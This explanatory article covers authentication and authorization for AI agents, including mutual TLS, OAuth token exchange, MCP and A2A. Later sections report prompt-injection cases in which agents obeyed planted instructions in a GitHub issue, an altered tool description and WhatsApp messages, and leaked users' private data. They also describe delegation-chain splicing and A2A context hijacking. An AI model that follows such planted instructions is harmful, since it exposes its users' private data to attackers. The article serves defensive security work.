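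Short-lived certificates reduce the need to withdraw credentials, but they require constant renewal. If 1,000 agents each renew a one-hour certificate every 30 minutes, the issuer has to sign 48,000 certificates a day. If the issuer fails, the first agents lose access after 30 minutes and the last after an hour. If agents instead renew five-minute certificates halfway through, the first lose access after two and a half minutes. Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but this is true only while the issuer is working.

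The authority's own key also needs replacing from time to time. SecureDNA builds its root certificates into the software that laboratories run, so changing a root key means issuing new software to every laboratory. SPIFFE avoids this by publishing the current keys at a web address that other systems check regularly.

Trust between organisations is harder to automate. If ten companies each run their own authority and want to accept each other's agents, they need 45 agreements, one for each pair. A shared authority would reduce this to ten, one for each company, but a mistake by that authority would affect them all. The OpenID Foundation has invited developers to test whether an agent in one organisation can reach MCP servers in another. The tests use OAuth, clients' metadata documents and MCP's extension for company login systems, which let organisations build on web addresses and login systems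 they already have.

SecureDNA's developers wrote their own protocol instead of using mutual TLS. They told the researchers that they had avoided X.509, the certificate format that mutual TLS normally uses, because it was complicated, had little support in their programming language and did not let several parties share control of a root key. Their objections were reasonable, but their protocol had a flaw that mutual TLS does not have.

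### When simpler measures are enough

Many MCP servers would benefit more from basic checks than from certificates. Zhou and colleagues surveyed live servers and found that about 40% had no authentication. Requiring a valid token would keep strangers out of those servers and takes much less work than mutual TLS. The client can stop the false-metadata attack by comparing two web addresses and the mix-up attack by comparing two issuer names.

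DPoP is enough for many desktop assistants. It does not give the tool server the assistant's name, but a server open to the public may not need it.

Model Context Protocol has an official extension that lets programs running without a user authenticate directly to the authorization server. Another extension lets a company's central login system decide which tool servers its employees can use. Neither requires SPIFFE. Google Cloud also uses different methods for different needs. It gives agents on its own platform individual identities with certificates, recommends workload identity federation for agents that run elsewhere, and accepts simple API keys for services that do not need to identify the caller.

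The case for full mutual TLS is strongest inside one organisation, for hosted agents that move money or handle health records. The company controls both ends, so it can run one certificate authority without negotiating with anyone. Developers may not have to change the tool server. Kasselman and colleagues point to service meshes such as Istio and Linkerd, which place a small proxy beside each program that handles mutual TLS for it.

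A mesh can also protect tool servers that don't check authorization themselves. Huang and colleagues classified servers by how they check authorization, and almost a quarter carried out every request they received. If the proxy in front of such a server accepts only the board agent's certificate, requests from anyone else never reach the server. Tokens alone would not stop those requests, because the server's own code has to check the tokens. The proxy protects the server only if every route to the server goes through it.

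### Why a verified agent still needs a token

A certificate can show the file store that it is dealing with the board agent, but not what the agent may do. The file store could keep its own list of permissions for each name, which may be enough for an agent that does one job on its own behalf.

Granting permissions to the name on a certificate does not work for an agent that serves several people. Suppose Ana may read the board documents and Ben may not, and both use the same hosted assistant, which always connects with the same certificate. If the file store grants permissions to the certificate's name, it has to let the assistant read the board documents for both of them or for neither. The access token supplies the missing information, because it identifies the user who agreed, the scope and the expiry time.

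Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which SPIFFE identities secure the connections between programs, and tokens record which user has delegated a task to which agent. When a user asks an agent to summarise a document, the system exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that the document service can check. This approach can extend to longer chains of agents.

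The server needs to check that the certificate and the token belong together. Suppose a thief has a valid certificate for a test agent and steals Ana's token from the assistant. A file store that checks the certificate and the token separately will accept both, because each is genuine. If the token is bound to the assistant's certificate, the file store will see that the thief's certificate doesn't match and refuse the request. Google Cloud's agent identities use access tokens bound to each agent's own certificate in this way.

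## What can still go wrong when both ends are verified?

When every connection uses mutual TLS and every token works only with its holder's private key, each party knows who is at the other end of its own connection. But it may not know who made the original request several connections earlier, and a party that has proved its identity can still send harmful content.

### Where the user's identity disappears

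Suppose Ana asks the company's assistant for a German version of the board deck. The assistant gives the job to a translation agent that another company runs. The translation agent requests the deck from the file store, which fetches it from a cloud storage service. At each step, the two parties authenticate each other:

| Connection | Whom the receiver has verified | What the receiver can verify about Ana |
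|---|---|---|
| Ana to the assistant | Ana | That she has logged in |
| Assistant to translation agent | The assistant | Nothing |
| Translation agent to file store | The translation agent | Nothing |
| File store to storage service | The file store | Nothing |

The second connection carries no proof that the request is for Ana. The assistant can write "this is for Ana" in the task, but any agent could write that. If Ben, who isn't allowed to read the board documents, asked for the same translation, the file store would receive an identical request from the same verified agent.

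### Lost identities in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agents can assign each other tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now runs. An agent publishes a card listing its skills, address and accepted login methods. Other agents send it tasks over HTTPS without seeing how it carries them out.

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) looked for attacks on version 1.0.0 of the A2A protocol that work even when everyone follows its rules and turns on all its optional protections. It found 11 weaknesses.

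Even when both ends of every connection are verified, identity can be lost between connections. A2A agents identify themselves when they connect, but the tasks they send contain no user identity. Suppose the translation agent passes part of Ana's job to a glossary agent, which needs a login for a paid dictionary. The glossary agent pauses and sends a request for the login back through the translation agent and the assistant to Ana. The request does not name the agent that needs the login, so Ana sees a request from her own assistant. She obtains the login and sends it down the chain, where a malicious translation agent can keep a copy and use it later. The dictionary's operator cannot judge the request either, because A2A does not show who started the chain or which agent will use the login.

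Another weakness concerns contexts, the stored conversations that let an agent build on earlier tasks. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. If a competitor with its own valid account at the translation agent learns the ID of Ana's context, it could send a new task with that ID. The agent may then answer using Ana's conversation, including text from the board deck. The competitor's messages also stay in the context, where they can distort Ana's later translations.

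The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements. From these they built a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 transitions between them, then searched the map for sequences that break A2A's security goals. Five searches produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four that existing rules already prevent, and discarded one duplicate.

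For three of the findings, including the two above, the researchers also wrote formal models and used software to search them for violations. In each model, the attack was possible under A2A's existing rules but not after they added their fix. This is good evidence that the rules permit the attacks, but they did not reproduce the attacks on running agents, and a particular product may have its own checks.

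To protect contexts, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each one and refuse everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. For chains of agents, they propose that every login request include a signed token naming the original user and each agent in the chain. Any credential Ana then sends should work at only one service and only with the final agent's key, so agents in the middle could pass it on but not use it. The researchers want these rules in the protocol itself, because the protection fails if one agent in the chain ignores them. They reported both weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

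### The confused deputy

A server can also verify who is calling and still use the wrong authority to carry out the request. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story about a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging messages. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

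Nobody in this case used a false identity. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file.

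The file store is in the same position as the compiler if it reads the cloud storage with one credential that opens every employee's files. When Ben's agent requests the board deck, the storage service receives the file store's credential and returns the deck, whether or not Ben is allowed to read it. The file store can prevent this only by checking Ben's permissions itself, and its developers have to get that check right for every tool they offer.

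Model Context Protocol describes a version of the problem that involves approval pages. Suppose a tool server gives agents access to a calendar service, where it uses a single client ID for all of its users:

1. Ana approves the tool server once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser as a record of that approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the tool server, with a return address on the attacker's own website, and sends Ana a login link.
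3. Ana clicks the link. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The tool server sends its one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now reach Ana's calendar through the tool server.

The calendar service correctly identified both Ana and the tool server, but it could not detect that the tool server was now working for a different client. MCP therefore requires such tool servers to get the user's approval for each new client before contacting the other service. Their approval page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests and its return address.

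### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

A file store could try to preserve Ana's identity by forwarding her token to the storage service. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

Passthrough works only if the file store skips its audience check and accepts tokens meant for the storage service. An attacker who steals such a token elsewhere can then use the file store to take data out. The storage service may also accept the token as properly checked when the file store has only forwarded it. A client that holds a token for the storage service can call that service directly, bypassing any monitoring or rate limits in the file store.

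Model Context Protocol's rules require the file store to use a separate token issued by the storage service's authorization server. The rules do not specify whose permissions that token should represent. A file store that uses one powerful credential for everyone complies with the ban on token passthrough, but it does not pass Ana's identity to the storage service and can still become a confused deputy.

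### A token that names the user and the agent

Token exchange can preserve both identities. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the standard method, RFC 8693, in 2020. The assistant sends the authorization server Ana's token, called the subject token, and a credential of its own, called the actor token. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token for the next service. For Ana's assistant, the new token might contain these fields:

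```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "company-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1796212800,
  "exp": 1796213100
}
```

The `sub` field names Ana, and the `act` field names the assistant as the actor, the party using her authority. The standard also allows tokens that name no actor, which let an agent impersonate the user. Jones writes in an early draft that "when A is impersonating B, A is B". A service that received such a token therefore could not tell the assistant from Ana.

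The `client_id` field in many tokens does not solve this. According to the IETF's draft *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), that field identifies a client's registration, and services should not have to infer the acting party from it.

The sample token lets the file store verify that the company's login system allowed the assistant to read files for Ana during a specific five-minute period. The file store can apply Ana's permissions, so the same request on Ben's behalf would fail, and it can log both the assistant's name and Ana's. It cannot verify that the assistant sent the request, because the sample is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. If the login system adds the fingerprint of the assistant's key to the token, the file store can verify the sender too.

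### Longer chains of agents

When the translation agent takes over the job, it can exchange the token again. The new token lists the translation agent as the current actor and the assistant, in a nested `act` field, as the previous actor. Each further exchange adds another layer.

The token's signature proves that the last authorization server issued it, but not that the earlier actors it names are correct, because the server may have copied those names from a previous token without any means of checking them. RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and calls earlier actors "informational only".

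*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, describes how a malicious agent could create a false delegation chain. Suppose the translation agent has Ana's token and also obtains the credential of a payroll agent that works only for Ben. It sends both to the authorization server. Both are genuine, but the standard does not require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server could then issue a signed token that identifies the payroll agent as acting for Ana.

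Ignoring earlier actors is not a complete defence, because this attack falsifies the current actor as well as the history. The `may_act` field in Ana's token can list the agents allowed to act for her, and the authorization server can refuse all others. A key-bound credential for the payroll agent would also stop a thief who had copied the credential but not its key, though it would not stop two malicious agents working together. The write-up bases the attack on the text of the standard and reports no product tests, and some products may already compare the two tokens.

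*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking the whole actor chain. The draft offers six variants, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service may see. It expires on 17 December 2026 and is not a standard.

### How a company's login system can vouch for both parties

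A company's login system already identifies its employees and can control which tools they may use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension for enterprise-managed authorization, which it lists as final, that lets the login system pass on those permissions. Employees no longer have to approve each tool server separately, and administrators can see and control which servers are in use.

The extension relies on an identity assertion grant, a short-lived signed statement that a certain user may reach a certain tool server through a certain client. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers, shows how a client called `finance-agent` gets access for a user called Alice:

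1. Alice logs in to the company's login system as usual.
2. The client sends the login system proof of her login and asks for a statement covering the tool server. If company policy forbids the access, the login system refuses.
3. The client sends the statement to the tool server's authorization server and proves its own identity with a secret.
4. The authorization server checks the statement and issues an access token.

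In the guide's example, the statement names Alice, `finance-agent`, the authorization server, the tool server and the scope `notes:read`. It lasts five minutes and works once. The authorization server must confirm that the client named in the statement is the one that just proved its identity, so a thief who copies only the statement cannot use it. The authorization server must also take the scope and the tool server from the statement rather than from the client's request, where the client could write anything.

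The Python software also requires developers to enter the authorization server's address in advance, and never gets it from the tool server. A rogue tool server therefore cannot send the client to a fake login server that would collect the secret and the statement.

As in Carleton's scheme for cloud-based agents, there is no refresh token. The client needs a new statement for each access token, so Alice loses access soon after the company withdraws it.

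This method requires a client that can keep a secret, which rules out an ordinary desktop assistant. The access token in the example is still a bearer token. The statement covers only the path from the client to the tool server, so if the server then contacts another service, it has to preserve Alice's identity in some other way.

### A gateway for a whole company

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a working system that combines several of these methods. In August they reported that it handled authentication for dozens of internally built MCP servers. Before the system was introduced, each team handled authentication its own way. Some servers had none because their developers considered them internal, and others shared one key among all callers. When an employee left, someone had to contact every team.

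All requests now go through a central gateway, which verifies the caller and chooses the credential for the next service. It distinguishes three cases, two of which involve service accounts, meaning accounts that belong to a program instead of a person:

| Caller | Credential that the gateway uses | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| A person using their own account | A token for that person | The person's |
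| An automated job | A service account's credential | The service account's |
| A person using a shared service account | The service account's credential, after a check that the person may use it | The service account's |

Without the check in the last row, anyone who could reach the tool would get all the service account's permissions, making the gateway a confused deputy. The gateway records both the person and the service account. An automated job cannot get a token for a person, so a misconfigured overnight task cannot read an employee's mail.

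When an agent acts for a person, the gateway requires a token from an exchange, with the person in the `sub` field and the agent in `act`. In the most common configuration mistake, administrators set the login system to look for the gateway's name as the audience of the agent's first token. The login system had issued that token for the agent itself, so its audience was the agent. Kumar and colleagues say that longer chains of agents get a complete and cryptographically bound trail. That claim is stronger than RFC 8693 supports, because the standard does not require proof of the earlier steps.

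The paper describes experience and reports no measurements of speed, errors or attacks prevented. Its best evidence of a benefit is an anecdote about a security review in which reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month. The question could be answered with one search of the gateway's log, but had been impossible to answer when each server kept its own records.

After a person logs in, the gateway keeps the token and gives the client a session handle to send with each request. This keeps tokens off employees' laptops, but the paper describes no check that ties the handle to the client, so a thief who copied the handle might be able to use it like a bearer token. Because the gateway renews expired tokens automatically, a short token lifetime would not end the thief's access.

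### When verified parties follow planted instructions

A message can be unsafe to act on even when the chain of identities behind it is complete and accurate. A2A agents can sign their cards, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that the signature proves who published a card, not that the listed skills are real. A malicious agent could sign a card under its true name, offer to translate financial documents, and keep every document it received.

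Honest services can also deliver harmful content that someone else wrote. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with a user who has a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in the public repository, so the attacker posts a report that contains instructions for AI agents. The user then asks an agent to look at the open reports. In the test, the agent followed the planted instructions and published information from the private repositories in the public one, including the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

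The user's own client sent every request, GitHub's official MCP server received them, and the user had authorised the connection. Mutual TLS and key-bound tokens would have confirmed all this. The demonstration worked without a malicious or compromised tool. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem on its server alone, because the fault lies in how the agent combines text from strangers with access to private data.

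Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two tests with an agent that could read and send WhatsApp messages. In one, the user had also connected a tool server that belonged to the attacker. The server offered a harmless tool until the user had approved it, then changed the tool's description to include instructions for the agent. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp. The agent never had to call the attacker's tool, because it reads the descriptions of all its tools.

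In the other test, the attacker controlled no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. This attack was somewhat harder to carry out, but the agent still leaked information about the user's contacts.

A certificate for the attacker's tool server would not have helped, because it would have correctly identified the server the user had approved. That approval gave little protection, because some clients do not tell users when a tool's description changes. The agent asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window showed only the harmless beginning unless the user scrolled sideways. In the GitHub case, the client asks for confirmation by default, but many users choose to allow all calls.

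These tests used 2025 models, but the problem remained a year later. In June, *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) reported on research in which instructions hidden in a WhatsApp message caused Google's Gemini assistant to leak the user's data. The assistant read the instructions in the message's notification, and the user did not have to click anything.

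The NSA advises organisations to treat the output of every tool and model as untrusted, even when they have already vetted its source. It also advises them to log the output and check it before passing it to the next step. This matters most in chains of agents. If Ana's deck contains planted text, the translation agent may include that text in the result it sends to the assistant, even though both sides of the connection are correctly identified.

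### Scope limits what a misled agent can do

A misled agent has a current token and the right key, so neither a short lifetime nor proof of identity gets in its way. Its permissions still do. In the GitHub demonstration, the damage depended on three abilities: the agent could read text from strangers, read private data and publish where strangers could see the result. Taking away one of these changes what the same planted report can achieve:

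| What the agent may do | Worst likely result of the planted report |
|---|---|
| Read and write in all repositories | The agent publishes private data |
| Read and write in the public repository only | The agent posts false or unwanted content there |
| Read all repositories but write in none | The agent misleads the user, or leaks data through another tool |

Invariant Labs recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need and limiting them to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning does not depend on the product, because an agent cannot reveal the contents of private repositories it cannot reach.

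Access limits have to apply to everything an agent can use during a task, taken together. Suppose a company replaces one broad token with two narrow ones, one for reading private repositories and one for writing to a public one. A thief who steals one token can do less than before, but an agent that holds both can still be misled into copying private data into the public repository. To prevent this, the company would need to give the two jobs to separate agents or block the agent from publishing after it reads anything private.

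Narrow permissions cannot remove the risk when an agent has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send replies, as it does when answering customers' emails. A company can restrict the recipients, or have a person approve each reply in a window that shows the whole message. The tokens and logs would not reveal the problem afterwards, because they would show the correct user and agent even though the instruction came from someone else.

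### When an attacker controls a verified party

An attacker who takes over a client or tool server can use its keys without having to mislead it. The other party then has a correctly authenticated connection to a compromised machine.

Local tool servers give attackers an easy way in because they often run with the same privileges as the client. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an attacker can hide harmful code in the server or in the command that starts it. MCP therefore requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the complete command and ask for approval before running it. It also recommends running local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access only to the folders and network addresses they need. A sandbox still helps if the user approves a harmful program, but it would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, in which the malicious server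 only supplied text.

An attacker can do the most damage by taking over a component that many others trust. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway stores employees' tokens and the credentials of shared service accounts. An attacker who controlled the gateway could act as any of those employees across dozens of tool servers, and the servers would accept the requests because they trust the gateway to verify callers. The gateway's log, which made the security review easy, would no longer be reliable.

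Other systems can still limit and record what a compromised machine does. The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only listed destinations, and logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. At least some of those records should be kept where the compromised machine cannot change them. For example, if the translation agent is compromised, the file store's log can show that the agent requested 100 board documents when Ana had asked for one translation.
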